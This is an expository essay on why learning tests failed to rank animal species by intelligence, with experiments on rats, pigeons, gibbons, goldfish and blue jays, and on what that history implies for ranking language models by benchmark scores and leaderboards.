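# Why learning tests failed to rank animal species by intelligence, and what that implies for ranking AI models by benchmark

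## What a ranking by test score assumes

For much of the twentieth century, comparative psychologists, who study behaviour and mind across animal species, tried to rank species by intelligence. They gave animals learning tasks and compared the scores. AI researchers and companies now rank language models in a similar way, by running many models on the same test questions and publishing a table ordered by score. The animal tests failed to produce a valid ranking. Whether the AI rankings have the same faults depends on what each kind of ranking assumes.

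The animal work goes back to Charles Darwin. *The comparative psychology of intelligence* (Macphail, 1987) recounts that the theory of evolution led psychologists to expect some continuity between animal and human minds. They looked for it in intelligence, which they studied mainly through learning. In a typical experiment, an animal chose between two objects or two places, with food at one of them. The experimenter counted the trials or errors the animal needed before it chose correctly almost every time, then compared the count with that of another species. The comparison rested on the assumption that animals on different rungs of an evolutionary ladder differ in intelligence only by degree. The psychologist M. E. Bitterman, who described this assumption in *The Evolution of Intelligence* (1965), disputed it after testing animals from fish to monkeys.

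Macphail reviewed the experiments on vertebrates and concluded that none had demonstrated a difference in intellect between any two nonhuman species. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) reports that the published replies were mostly negative. Still, after most of a century of testing, the field could not agree whether a goldfish and a monkey differ in intelligence at all.

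A large language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next word. "Large" refers to its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) puts the biggest models at billions and possibly trillions of parameters. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, divides each one into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one.

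A leaderboard is a public table that orders models by their benchmark scores. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a prominent one, the Intelligence Index. As of November 2026, it is a weighted average of nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The company calls the result "a helpful synthesis of overall language model intelligence".

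Benchmark scores can affect both spending and regulation. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one benchmark. They also expect benchmarks to be fundamental when regulators decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks under the EU's AI Act.

### From score to rank

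Drawing a conclusion about subjects from their test scores assumes that the test requires the same thing of every subject and that the group of subjects suits the conclusion.

A *task demand* is anything a subject must be able to do, perceive or want in order to succeed at a test. A rat that earns food by pressing the correct lever has to learn which lever is correct, but it also has to see the levers, push one down, and want the food. If the test is meant to measure learning, these other requirements are *incidental demands*, meaning task demands other than the ability being tested.

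Incidental demands can be hard to spot. Early studies concluded that dogs cannot keep track of a hidden object, because dogs did badly when an experimenter hid a reward in a container, moved the container out of sight, left the reward there and then showed them the empty container. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes later work which found that the container distracted the dogs and that they were tracking it instead of the reward. The test therefore required dogs to ignore the container, an incidental demand that nobody had intended.

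Bitterman used the term *contextual variable* for a difference in test conditions, such as hunger, reward or apparatus, that changes scores without a difference in the ability being tested. Macphail explains that giving every animal exactly the same test doesn't solve this problem, because one species may care less for the reward, see less well, or have wings where another has hands. The experimenter can't equalise these things between species either. Macphail points out, for example, that it makes no sense to compare a level of hunger in one species with a level of hunger in another.

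Language models, too, can be tested identically and still face unequal demands. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 21.1% required answers in a specific structured format, and some models have difficulty with the format itself. Language models also read text in chunks of characters, called tokens, and a long number can be split at awkward places. Voudouris and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which models did much better at sums when researchers split the numbers from right to left, so the standard chunking had been hiding some of the models' arithmetic ability. Artificial Analysis lists "identical conditions" among its principles but makes some allowances. On a test of long documents, it gives models that can take images pictures of the pages along with the text, and gives other models only the text. That seems reasonable, but the two kinds of model may not be taking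 the same test.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, where the thing of interest, such as a personality trait, can't be observed directly. Only 53.4% of the articles Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence that their benchmark had construct validity.

### A worked example

Suppose that each item on a test takes two steps. The target step, such as working out a sum, uses the ability the test is meant to measure. The incidental step requires something else, such as writing the answer in a form that the scoring program accepts. A subject gets the point only if it passes both steps. If we assume for simplicity that the steps are independent, its chance of getting the point is the product of its chances of passing each step.

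| | Target step | Incidental step | Score (both steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| System B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |

B leads by 0.63 to 0.54. Remove the incidental step and A leads by 0.9 to 0.7. Neither system has changed.

Write *t* for the probability of passing the target step and *i* for the incidental one. The weaker system at the target step, B, comes out ahead whenever

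$$\frac{i_B}{i_A} > \frac{t_A}{t_B}.$$

Here the left side is 1.5 and the right side is about 1.29. An incidental demand that both systems meet equally well can therefore narrow the gap between their scores but cannot reverse their order. If both passed the incidental step with probability 0.6, A would still lead, 0.54 to 0.42. The order reverses only if B is better than A at the incidental step, and the closer the two are at the target step, the smaller the advantage B needs. If A and B passed the target step with probabilities 0.90 and 0.88, B would need an advantage of little more than 2% at the incidental step to overtake A. Rankings are therefore easiest to reverse among close competitors, where people tend to care about them most.

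A longer test would make B's lead more certain, but the lead would still come from the incidental step. With 100 independent items per system, the nine-point gap has a standard error of about seven points, and A would finish ahead by luck roughly one time in ten. With 1,000 items, the standard error falls to about two points, and B is almost certain to finish ahead. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. That is a real weakness, but correcting it would not change the source of B's lead.

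A tester also cannot tell from the scores alone what happened, since 0.63 could equally be 0.9 times 0.7. Someone has to measure the incidental step separately, as Bean and colleagues recommend for things like output format. In the example, dividing A's score of 0.54 by its 0.6 on the incidental step gives back the 0.9. This works if the tester knows what the incidental step is. Macphail worried that no finite list of contextual variables exists, so a tester can never be sure of having checked them all. Colombo and Scarf quote this worry and partly share it, but they answer that some candidates are much more plausible than others. Few people would attribute a species difference to a small change in the size of the pictures, but an apparatus that keeps an animal from taking in the picture properly is a plausible cause.

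### The group has to fit the conclusion

The *comparison group* is the set of species or models tested against one another. Suppose an experimenter tests goldfish, pigeons and rats, and the rats do best. Even if the experimenter controlled for every incidental demand, the result would apply only to those three species. It would not show that mammals in general learn better than birds, or how learning evolved, because none of these living species descends from another.

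The same three species may be adequate for a different purpose, and Macphail defended Bitterman's choice of distantly related animals on these grounds. Bitterman wanted to know whether all animals learn in basically the same way. One well-established difference in kind between any two species would have shown that they don't, so it made sense to pick animals as unlike each other as possible.

A leaderboard of the AI models on sale can help a shopper choose among them. A researcher who wants to know whether one training method produces more able models than another needs to compare models that differ in training method and little else, and a list of the models companies happened to release seldom meets that condition. The entries may not be separate models, either. The results that Artificial Analysis published in September 2026 included five versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which were one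 model at five settings of reasoning effort.

### Three conclusions from the same table

People use rankings to support claims of very different strength, often without saying which one they have in mind.

The most modest claim that a ranking can support is that one system does a particular job best under particular conditions. In the worked example, this rightly favours B if a company needs sums in that exact format and will run the systems just as the tester did, because the format is then part of the job. The claim needs a test that resembles the job and has enough items to rule out luck. Tests that resemble the job are uncommon, as fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used complete real-world tasks.

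A stronger claim is that one system has more of some ability, such as mathematical reasoning. Kearns observes that users and policymakers care whether a model can do mathematics much more than how it does on any one mathematics benchmark. This stronger claim depends on construct validity. The systems must not differ much in how well they meet the test's incidental demands, and the items must represent the whole ability. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score would not predict performance on problems with large numbers.

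The strongest claim, that one system is more intelligent overall, requires a valid measure of each of several abilities and a defensible way of combining them. When each system is better at something, their ranking depends on how the abilities are weighted. On September 4, 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led its index, with GPT-6 Astra behind it. Later that month the company replaced one component test and upgraded another to a harder version, which together carried 15% of the weight, after which the two models tied at 53. Claude Fable 5.1 was better at long office projects, while GPT-6 Astra was better at work in a computer terminal and at automating business workflows. A buyer can choose between them based on the work they need done, but calling either model more intelligent overall requires a justification for the weights.

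Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, describe an unsuccessful search for a single task that would measure intelligence along one dimension. They argue that a group of animals with better general cognition should do better in a variety of unrelated situations, which is a much more demanding standard than doing better on one task. Colombo and Scarf would replace the overall comparison of species with comparisons of specific, measurable capacities.

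### The proposal to learn from animal research

Several researchers have recently argued that people who test AI should study this history. Voudouris and colleagues, who work in cognitive science, suggest that AI researchers adopt the methods of comparative cognition to avoid overstating or understating what AI systems can do. Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a machine-learning conference paper, propose five principles from animal research and test them on one kind of reasoning in language models. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of her NeurIPS 2025 keynote, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell urges AI researchers to borrow experimental methods from the study of babies and animals.

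Rane and colleagues acknowledge the objection that language models consume so much data and depend so heavily on language that comparing them with any biological mind may not be worthwhile. They reply that animals are also extremely diverse, and the methods for comparing them have still worked. That is a fair reason to try the methods on language models, but it doesn't guarantee that they will work on something that isn't an animal.

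The table below sets out the parallel as a hypothesis for later sections to test. In the table, a *scaffold* is the software around a model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and retries during a test. A *model family* is a set of models that share ancestry through common base weights, training data or distillation. Base weights are the parameters from which developers start further training, and distillation means training one model on the outputs of another.

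| Animal research | AI evaluation | Why the parallel might hold | Where it might break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Model | Each is the unit that the ranking puts in order | A species consists of varied individuals; copies of a model are identical |
| Apparatus | Scaffold | Each can help or hinder a subject without changing its ability | A scaffold may also be part of the product that people use |
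| Rearing and training | Training data and further training | Each determines what the subject has met before the test | Developers often keep training data secret |
| Lineage | Model family | Shared ancestry makes subjects alike | A model can inherit from several unrelated models at once |

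## The learning tasks used to rank animals, and how the orders came apart

Edward Thorndike brought the comparison of animal minds into the laboratory at the turn of the twentieth century. He gave fishes, chickens, cats, dogs and monkeys a series of similar tasks, and some did much better than others. Monkeys, for example, seemed to learn more than cats and to learn it faster. Bitterman (1975), in *The Comparative Analysis of Learning*, stresses that apart from such differences of degree, learning looked much the same in every species. Thorndike suggested that all animals, including humans, learn by one process. When an action brings pleasure, the animal connects it with the situation and becomes more likely to repeat it there. He attributed the differences in performance to how much a given reward strengthens the connection in each species. If he was right, all species have the same kind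 of intelligence in different amounts, and a learning score might measure the amount.

In a 1954 monograph, Harold Fink tried to compare species on a single maze. His Arrow Maze had four alleys, and an animal first had to find food at the end of one of them. After it made ten runs in a row without an error, Fink moved the food to a second alley, then to a third and a fourth. He tested 9 pigs, 10 dogs, 10 cats, 10 chickens, 20 rats, 45 turtles and tortoises, one goat and one rabbit. He also tested 50 blindfolded college students, who traced a version of the maze with a finger. Thomas (1986), in *Vertebrate Intelligence*, gives the resulting order, with opossums added from a later experiment. Humans came first, followed by opossums, pigs, dogs, eastern painted turtles, the goat, chickens, rats, the rabbit and cats. The other turtles and tortoises came last.

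Fink knew that the animals differed in more than learning ability, and he tried to compensate. Turtles are slow, so he gave them 30 minutes for each run and gave dogs 1.3 minutes. But animals learn to connect two events more easily when they happen close together. A dog reaches the food soon after choosing an alley, while a turtle may take many minutes, so the extra time did not remove the turtle's disadvantage. Fink also scored the animals in three ways, by the trials they needed, the trials on which they made an error and the wrong alleys they entered. The three orders agreed by about 90%. That is some evidence that the order was stable, but all three counts came from the same runs and would have shared any fault in them. Thomas points out that every species eventually learned the whole sequence, so the table ranks only how quickly they learned it.

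### Learning sets

Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, devised a task that looked like a better measure of intelligence than speed in a maze. A monkey faces a tray with two shallow wells, each covered by a different object, and one well holds food. The monkey pushes one object aside and takes any food beneath it. On the next trial the food is under the same object, which may have moved to the other side. *Harlow, Harry* (Thomas, 2012), an encyclopedia entry, describes the usual version, in which the monkey gets six trials with one pair of objects and then starts again with a new pair.

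The monkey has to guess on the first trial of each problem, because the experimenter has picked the correct object at random, but the result gives it all the information it needs. If it finds food under the object it chose, it should choose that object again, and otherwise it should switch to the other one. Psychologists call this rule "win-stay, lose-shift". An animal that always follows it gets half of its first choices right and every later choice right, so the second trial shows most clearly whether an animal has learned the rule.

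In Harlow's 1949 experiment, monkeys worked through 344 problems of this kind. Medin (1972), in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*, reports that they chose correctly on 52% of second trials in the first eight problems, barely better than guessing, and on more than 90% in the last 112. Harlow called this improvement a *learning set*, meaning that an animal learns new problems of one kind faster after practising on many of them. He also described it as learning to learn, which sounds much closer to intelligence than finding the right alley in a maze.

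The monkeys' mistakes followed patterns. Harlow found that a monkey might keep picking an object it liked, or keep avoiding one it disliked, whatever the result. It might favour the food well on one side. If the correct object had always been on the left, the monkey might choose the wrong one when the correct object first moved to the right. Sometimes a monkey that had just found food under one object tried the other, which Harlow attributed to a tendency to explore. A curious animal could therefore lose points on a problem it had already learned. Researchers also disagreed about what the improvement consisted of. Medin argued that monkeys could form learning sets by carrying over expectations of reward from one problem to similar ones, without any complex power of abstraction.

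Other researchers gave the task to more species, and in 1965 J. M. Warren put the curves for six of them on one graph, which Thomas (1999) reproduces in *"Learning to Learn" in the 1940s*. Rhesus monkeys were at the top, then squirrel monkeys and marmosets, then cats, with rats and squirrels at the bottom. William Hodos extended the graph to 16 species in 1970. The order also seemed to match brain anatomy. In 1977 Riddell and Corl compared the steepness of the curves for 13 species with three indices of brain development and found rank correlations of 0.87, 0.95 and 0.98. The highest correlation was with an estimate of how many neurons a species has beyond those it needs to stay alive.

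This was probably the best case anyone made for ranking animals by a learning task. The task measured something more interesting than speed, the order looked sensible, and an independent measure supported it. But results from birds and rats raised problems for the ranking.

In *Object-discrimination learning set and hypothesis behavior in the northern bluejay* (1971), Hunter and Kamil gave 700 problems to four hand-raised blue jays. The jays moved aside toys, wooden shapes and other small objects to get half a mealworm. In the last 100 problems, they chose correctly on 72% of second trials. That was better than the final scores of many non-primate mammals, including cats and rats, and about level with marmosets. It was still well short of the 90% that Harlow's rhesus monkeys had reached after half as many problems, so the top of the ranking did not change.

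The jays also seemed to improve in the same way as monkeys. Hunter and Kamil estimated which rule a bird was following from its first three choices in each problem, using a mathematical model that Marvin Levine had developed for monkeys. The estimated share of win-stay, lose-shift rose from 0.25 in the first third of the problems to 0.54 in the last third, while the share of choices that fitted no pattern fell from 0.27 to 0.08.

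*Learning set performance in the bluejay and the crow*, a University of Massachusetts thesis, reports that three crows, which belong to the same family of birds as blue jays, showed little or no sign of a learning set. Many of their errors came from favouring one side or one object. Crows may be worse at this kind of learning, or they may have had stronger preferences to overcome, and a score on second trials cannot separate the two explanations. Three birds are also very few to represent a species.

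Rats rely heavily on smell, but the objects in Harlow's task differ mainly in how they look. When Slotnick and Katz (1974) replaced the objects with odours in *Olfactory Learning-Set Formation in Rats*, rats formed learning sets. One objection was that the rats had learned no rule, and that practice had only rid them of habits that got in the way, such as favouring one side, which would have let them learn any new pair of odours quickly.

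Slotnick, Hanford and Hodos tested this objection with two groups of rats in *Can Rats Acquire an Olfactory Learning Set?* (2000). One group worked through many different pairs of odours. The control group spent its sessions on a single pair, long enough to lose any bad habits. The first group made almost no errors on new pairs. The controls were nearly perfect on the pair they knew but started at chance on new odours. So the first group's success depended on having solved many different problems. Hodos had previously drawn the 16-species graph.

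Rats, which had ranked near the bottom of the order, therefore performed almost perfectly when the experimenters changed which sense the task used. By 1974 Warren himself no longer read the graph as a ranking of learning, and wrote that it probably revealed much more about species' "sensitivity to visual cues". In the terms of the previous section, seeing the difference between two objects was an incidental demand, and some species met it better than others.

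The correlations with brain indices don't validate the ranking. Species with larger brains for their needs may also have had better eyesight for the task, so the indices could correlate with the scores even if the scores didn't measure learning. Rank correlations are also sensitive to a single misplaced species. If two rankings of 13 species agreed perfectly, moving one species from last place to second in one of them would cut the coefficient from 1 to about 0.64.

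The old ranking could still be defended. Fagan and Olton, in *Spatial Learning Set Acquisition in Rats*, observed that rats had readily formed learning sets only with odours, which suggested an ability tied to one sense. If that is right, a rhesus monkey that forms them by sight may still have the more general ability. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the curves on Warren's graph can't settle it, because testing it means giving each species the task through several senses.

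### Bitterman's alternative to scores

M. E. Bitterman had already concluded that comparing species by their numbers of trials or errors was a mistake. He proposed comparing "functional relations" instead, which Macphail explains as asking whether the same changes in a task affected different species in the same way. For example, an experimenter would ask whether turtles and rats both make fewer errors with practice, rather than which species makes more. This is appealing because a turtle that sees the colours poorly may make more errors throughout, but one might still expect it to improve.

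One of Bitterman's main tasks was *serial reversal learning*. An animal chooses between two panels, say one red and one green. A fish strikes the panel it chooses, a pigeon pecks it, and a monkey pushes it with a hand. The experimenter rewards only red until the animal prefers it, and then rewards only green. Once the animal prefers green, red becomes correct again, and so on for about 20 reversals. Bitterman looked at whether the animal made fewer errors in learning each new reversal.

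Bitterman ran the task with places as well as colours. In the spatial version, the correct panel is the one on the left or the one on the right. In the visual version, the colours swap sides at random, so the animal must also learn to ignore position. He reported in 1965 that monkeys, rats and pigeons improved on both versions, while turtles improved only on the spatial one. The fish he tested, African mouthbreeders, improved on neither, taking about as long on each reversal as on the last.

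His other main task was *probability learning*. Here neither option is always correct. In a typical experiment with a 70:30 ratio, red is correct on a random 70% of trials and green on the other 30%. An animal that chooses wrongly may correct itself, so every trial ends with food, and the experimenter records the first choice. The animal's best policy is to choose red every time, which makes 70% of its first choices correct. Bitterman called this maximizing. An animal that matches the ratio chooses red on 70% of trials and green on 30%, at random. It is right when it picks red and red is correct, or picks green and green is correct:

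$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58.$$

If the richer option is correct on a fraction *p* of trials, matching lowers the share of correct first choices by (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1) compared with maximizing. The difference is 12 percentage points at 70:30 and zero at 50:50. The animal lost less than this suggests, since a wrong first choice only meant having to make a second one.

Animals may also use other strategies, such as choosing whichever option was correct on the previous trial, or avoiding it. Calculating the scores these strategies would produce helps explain why Bitterman wanted more than a score.

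| What the animal does at 70:30 | Choices of the richer option | First choices correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the richer option | 100% | 70% |
| Matches the ratio at random | 70% | 58% |
| Repeats whatever was correct last time | 70% | 58% |
| Avoids whatever was correct last time | 30% | 42% |

Repeating the last correct choice produces the same two percentages as matching at random. An experimenter can tell them apart only by checking whether each choice depends on the trial before. Bitterman found that goldfish often matched at random. Rhesus monkeys tended to maximize at 70:30. At 50:50 they tended to avoid the option that had just been correct, a habit that causes no extra errors at that ratio but would cause many at 70:30. Rats usually maximized too, though they often repeated the last correct choice, and some suddenly switched from choosing a colour to choosing a side.

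Bitterman classed these results as "ratlike" if the animal improved over reversals or avoided random matching, and "fishlike" if it did not improve or matched randomly. The results formed a neat pattern across the tasks.

| | Spatial reversal | Spatial probability | Visual reversal | Visual probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey | Ratlike | Ratlike | Ratlike | Ratlike |
| Rat | Ratlike | Ratlike | Ratlike | Ratlike |
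| Pigeon | Ratlike | Ratlike | Ratlike | Fishlike |
| Turtle | Ratlike | Ratlike | Fishlike | Fishlike |
| Fish | Fishlike | Fishlike | Fishlike | Fishlike |

Bitterman took the table to show that, as one goes up the scale of animals, new ways of learning appear first in spatial problems and later in visual ones. William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell objected in 1969 that evolution has no such scale. The results also changed.

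### Fish that improve

In 1973 Bitterman and two colleagues gave three groups of goldfish a series of 24 reversals between red and green. One group saw the two colours at the start of each trial and, as usual, did not improve. A second group, which had to strike a white target to make the colours appear, did improve. A third group also had to strike the target, and the experimenters showed it a light of the correct colour while it ate its reward. This group made the fewest errors. The same species could look fishlike or ratlike depending on the procedure. Bitterman remarked that the three groups' learning curves would give very different estimates of how well goldfish learn, and he withdrew the claim that goldfish never improve over reversals.

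A similar problem had appeared in a mammal. In 1965 Herbert Friedman and David Marshall trained five tame opossums to switch between two positions. With four trials a day, the opossums did not improve consistently over 15 reversals. When the experimenters extended each day's session until the animal had mastered the current reversal, errors dropped sharply. Results from the short schedule alone would have placed the opossums with the fish in Bitterman's table.

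Fish improved only under special arrangements, whereas most other vertebrates improved under a wide variety of conditions, and Bitterman thought this difference still needed an explanation. He had some evidence about what the explanation might be. In one experiment, pigeons and goldfish learned to choose between red and green and then learned three reversals of that choice, and the experimenters tested their memory either a day or two weeks after each one. The pigeons' memory was almost perfect at first but got worse with each reversal. The goldfish remembered less well at first, and their memory did not change.

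Forgetting helps on this task because a pigeon that has forgotten yesterday's correct colour starts today's reversal with no preference to unlearn. Part of the improvement that had put pigeons above fish therefore came from remembering less, which is odd for a test of intelligence to reward and could not be seen from the error counts alone.

Even a difference in pattern may be only a difference in amount. Late in another long series of reversals, goldfish changed within each session mainly by responding more and more to the correct colour, while pigeons changed mainly by responding less and less to the wrong one. Yet Bitterman and a colleague could reproduce both patterns from the same five mathematical principles by changing five numbers, such as the rates of learning and forgetting. If this model is right, comparing the patterns of two species may not show whether they learn by the same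 process.

Practice at reversals also helped some species with Harlow's task, but which species benefited was again unexpected. Warren published a comparison of cats and rhesus monkeys in 1966. Training on reversals helped rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees learn later problems with new objects, but experiments with cats and squirrel monkeys did not find this benefit. *Positive transfer from successive reversal training to learning set in blue jays* (Kamil, Jones and colleagues, 1977) then reported it in blue jays. These results group a bird with rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and separate squirrel monkeys from rhesus monkeys.

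Some of Bitterman's results held up better. Random matching appeared or disappeared in goldfish and pigeons with small changes in training, but by 1975 nobody had demonstrated it in normal mammals. Researchers had found it in rats that had lost much of their cerebral cortex early in life, which suggests that the cortex may suppress matching. This pattern is harder to explain away than a difference in errors, but it would support a claim about how some animals choose, not an overall order of intelligence.

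### Refuting an order without showing equality

By the mid-1960s, the case against ranking species by learning scores was already strong. Citing Warren's 1965 review among other work, Bitterman wrote that attempts to find a meaningful relation between an animal's place in the classification of species and its scores had failed. He thought this was clearly because scores vary widely even within one species when contextual variables change. Macphail, who also cited Warren, expected most researchers to agree that vertebrates had not been shown to differ on simple tasks, such as learning that a sound signals food. The disagreement was about more complex tasks, such as learning sets.

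Hodos suggested that species could still be compared by testing each one under many conditions and using its best score. This would have helped the rats. But Bitterman pointed out that the best score still mixes different abilities. In the simple model from the previous section, suppose species A passes the sensory step of a task with probability 1 and the learning step with probability 0.7, while B's probabilities are at best 0.7 and 0.9. A's best score is 0.70 and B's is 0.63, although B is the better learner. Adding conditions will not reverse the order unless one of them makes up for B's weaker senses.

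The same reasoning applies when the scores are equal. Rats came close to making no errors with odours, and rhesus monkeys passed 90% with objects. The rats' result refutes a ranking that puts them near the bottom on the grounds that they can't form learning sets, but it doesn't show that the two species are equally good at forming them. They solved different versions of the task, and when both make hardly any errors, their scores can't differ much even if their abilities do.

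Macphail went further, arguing that since nobody had demonstrated a difference in intellect between nonhuman vertebrates, researchers should adopt the hypothesis that there isn't one. Past research supported him, because experimenters had repeatedly found an ability in a species that had seemed to lack it in an earlier experiment. In one case, pigeons did worse than rats in a radial maze, where an animal collects food from several arms and has to remember which it has already visited. Macphail suggested that the test conditions explained the difference. Other researchers then made fairly small changes to the maze and the training, and their pigeons did as well as the earlier rats.

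That record is a good reason to distrust the next report that some species has failed a test, but a weaker reason to believe that all species are equal. Incidental demands can hide real differences in ability as well as create differences in scores where ability is the same. Macphail also argued that when very different animals show the same kinds of learning, they probably share a mechanism. But pigeons and goldfish can both improve over reversals, and the memory experiment suggests that they may do so for different reasons. Rhesus monkeys may well learn some things better than cats do, but Warren's graph cannot establish that, and the experiments that discredited the graph do not rule it out.

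## How test conditions hid or created differences between species

Rats looked like poor learners in Harlow's task until experimenters replaced the objects with odours. Researchers have traced several other apparent differences between species to test conditions. In some cases, the species later succeeded at the task it had failed. In others, it still fails, and researchers have refuted only their first explanation for the failure.

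### Gibbons

Gibbons are small apes that swing through trees by their long, hooked hands. Scientific American's *Making the Case That Animals Are Impressively Smart* (2016), a column about a book by the primatologist Frans de Waal, gives a popular account of how a test made them look stupid. The animals had to use a thin stick to move a banana outside their enclosure close enough to pick up. Chimpanzees and some monkeys did this quickly, but gibbons failed. Benjamin Beck then realised that the task didn't suit their hands and redesigned it, and the gibbons did well.

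In his 1967 experiment, Beck gave four gibbons, tested one at a time, problems with strings laid out on a table that they could reach through the wire mesh of their enclosure. Gibbons have trouble picking a string off a flat surface, so Beck raised the ends of the strings above the table. In the simplest problem, he tied a piece of banana to the far end of a string and left the near end within reach. The gibbons solved this problem in under ten seconds on average.

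In the hardest problem, Beck tied one end of the string to the mesh, ran the string around a peg and left the other end loose near the gibbon, with the food partway along. Pulling the loose end did nothing. Pulling the tied end first moved the food away from the gibbon, then brought it closer once the string came clear of the peg. All four gibbons solved the problem in about a minute and a half on average, and Beck compared them favourably with chimpanzees that had faced similar problems.

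Beck's result is a little weaker than the popular story suggests. He raised the strings for every gibbon, so the experiment can't show how much the raising helped. The gibbons pulled the wrong end first in 11 of the 12 hardest trials they solved, and they also pulled strings that had no food attached. Monkeys do well on string problems too, so success on them doesn't show that gibbons are as clever as chimpanzees. Gibbons don't always fail with sticks, either; in 1927 two researchers described a captive gibbon that used a rake to pull in food. Still, failing a test that requires picking up something thin and flat is a poor reason to rank gibbons below other apes.

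### Pigeons and sameness

The best-documented case concerns whether pigeons can learn the idea of "same". Psychologists test this with a task called *matching to sample*. A pigeon faces three keys in a row. The middle key shows a sample, either a circle or a vertical line, and the side keys show one of each. The pigeon gets food if it pecks the side key that matches the sample.

A pigeon can get every trial of a matching task right without any idea of sameness. Colombo and Scarf describe three ways to solve the task. The pigeon may memorise each whole display and which side to peck. It may learn a separate rule for each sample, such as "if the middle is a circle, peck the circle". Or it may learn the general rule to peck whatever matches the sample.

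Call the two stimuli A and B, and write each display from left to right. The possible displays are AAB and BBA, where the left key is correct, and BAA and ABB, where the right key is correct. In general, any of *n* stimuli can be the sample, any of the other *n* − 1 can be the wrong choice, and the correct key can be on either side. The number of displays is therefore

$$2n(n-1),$$

which is 4 for two stimuli and 12 for three.

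| What the pigeon learns | Items to learn with two stimuli | Items to learn with three stimuli | Prediction for new stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct side for each display | 4 | 12 | Has to start again |
| The correct choice for each sample | 2 | 3 | Has to start again |
| The general matching rule | 1 | 1 | Continues to do well |

The last column shows why experimenters use a *transfer test*, which uses new material to check whether a subject learned the general rule or only the training items. For example, after training a pigeon with a circle and a line, they might test it with red and green. Results often fall between full transfer and none. If a pigeon needs 500 trials to learn the original task and 50 to learn it with new stimuli, most researchers would credit it with the general rule, but Colombo and Scarf ask what they should conclude if it needs 100 with the new stimuli.

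A group of infant chimpanzees took 816 trials to reach about 85% correct, then stayed at that level through their first 24 trials with new stimuli. Monkeys also did well. Early experiments with pigeons mostly found no transfer to new stimuli, or only weak signs of it, so pigeons seemed to lack an ability that primates have.

Pigeons that had trained with red and green did fairly well with yellow and blue, but this did not show that they had learned to match. Pigeons treat yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green, so they could have applied their old rules to the new colours.

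Researchers then required different groups of pigeons to peck the sample 0, 1, 10 or 20 times before the side keys lit up. The groups that made 0 or 1 peck failed the transfer test. The group that made 10 did about as well with new stimuli as with familiar ones, and the group that made 20 did equally well with both. When no pecks are required, all three stimuli appear together and the pigeon has no reason to treat the sample in the middle as special. After 20 pecks at the sample alone, it is more likely to compare the sample with what appears next.

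Colombo's team also required 20 pecks and was surprised when its pigeons failed. It had trained them with two stimuli, whereas the successful pigeons had trained with three. When the team trained another group with three stimuli and 20 pecks, those pigeons transferred very well. Colombo and Scarf argue that a pigeon can memorise four displays but finds twelve difficult, so it learns the matching rule instead. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since a pigeon could also have avoided memorising twelve displays by learning three separate rules, one for each sample. The transfer test shows that the pigeons learned something more general, but the number of displays doesn't explain why.

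Monkeys had needed only one response to the sample and two training stimuli. Once pigeons had to peck the sample 20 times and were trained with three stimuli, the two species performed almost identically. Both transferred to a new colour and a new shape after training on shapes, but failed with two new shapes after training that included a colour. The shared failure is evidence that they learned in similar ways, because species that learned in quite different ways would be less likely to fail the same test.

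Transfer tests can also make pigeons look worse than they are. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* (Zentall, 2021) points out that pigeons tend to fear new things, so their scores may fall when a new stimulus appears even if they know the rule. It describes an experiment that avoided this problem by using only familiar colours. Some of the pigeons had learned to choose the colour that did *not* match the sample. The experimenters then replaced one of the two choices with a familiar colour that the pigeon had never seen with that sample. Replacing the correct colour made little difference to the pigeons' scores, but replacing the matching colour lowered them a lot. If the pigeons had learned a correct colour for each sample, replacing the correct colour should have lowered their scores more. They were apparently finding the match and choosing the other colour.

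Colombo and Scarf found that test conditions had a similar effect in a task about order. Pigeons and monkeys can both learn to touch five pictures, A to E, in a fixed sequence. When experimenters then showed them only two of the pictures at a time, monkeys did well with every pair, while pigeons performed at chance unless the pair included A or E. Researchers took this as strong evidence that only monkeys remember the sequence as an ordered list. But going from five pictures to ten pairs is a big change. Colombo and Scarf trained four pigeons on a four-picture sequence and mixed 4 trials showing only B and C with 36 ordinary trials. All four did very well over 16 such B and C trials. Monkeys had also taken longer to respond when the first picture of a pair came later in the sequence, while pigeons had not. Better accuracy on B and C doesn't explain that difference.

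### Dogs and hidden objects

As an earlier section described, dogs did badly when an experimenter carried a reward out of sight in a container and left it there. Psychologists call this an *invisible displacement* test. In a *visible displacement* test, the animal can watch the reward move from one hiding place to another. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) cites a 2014 experiment by Corsin Müller and colleagues in which dogs did worse even on visible displacement when the experimenter moved the reward with a device. The paper also cites later work that used several independent measures and suggests that dogs do understand that hidden objects continue to exist.

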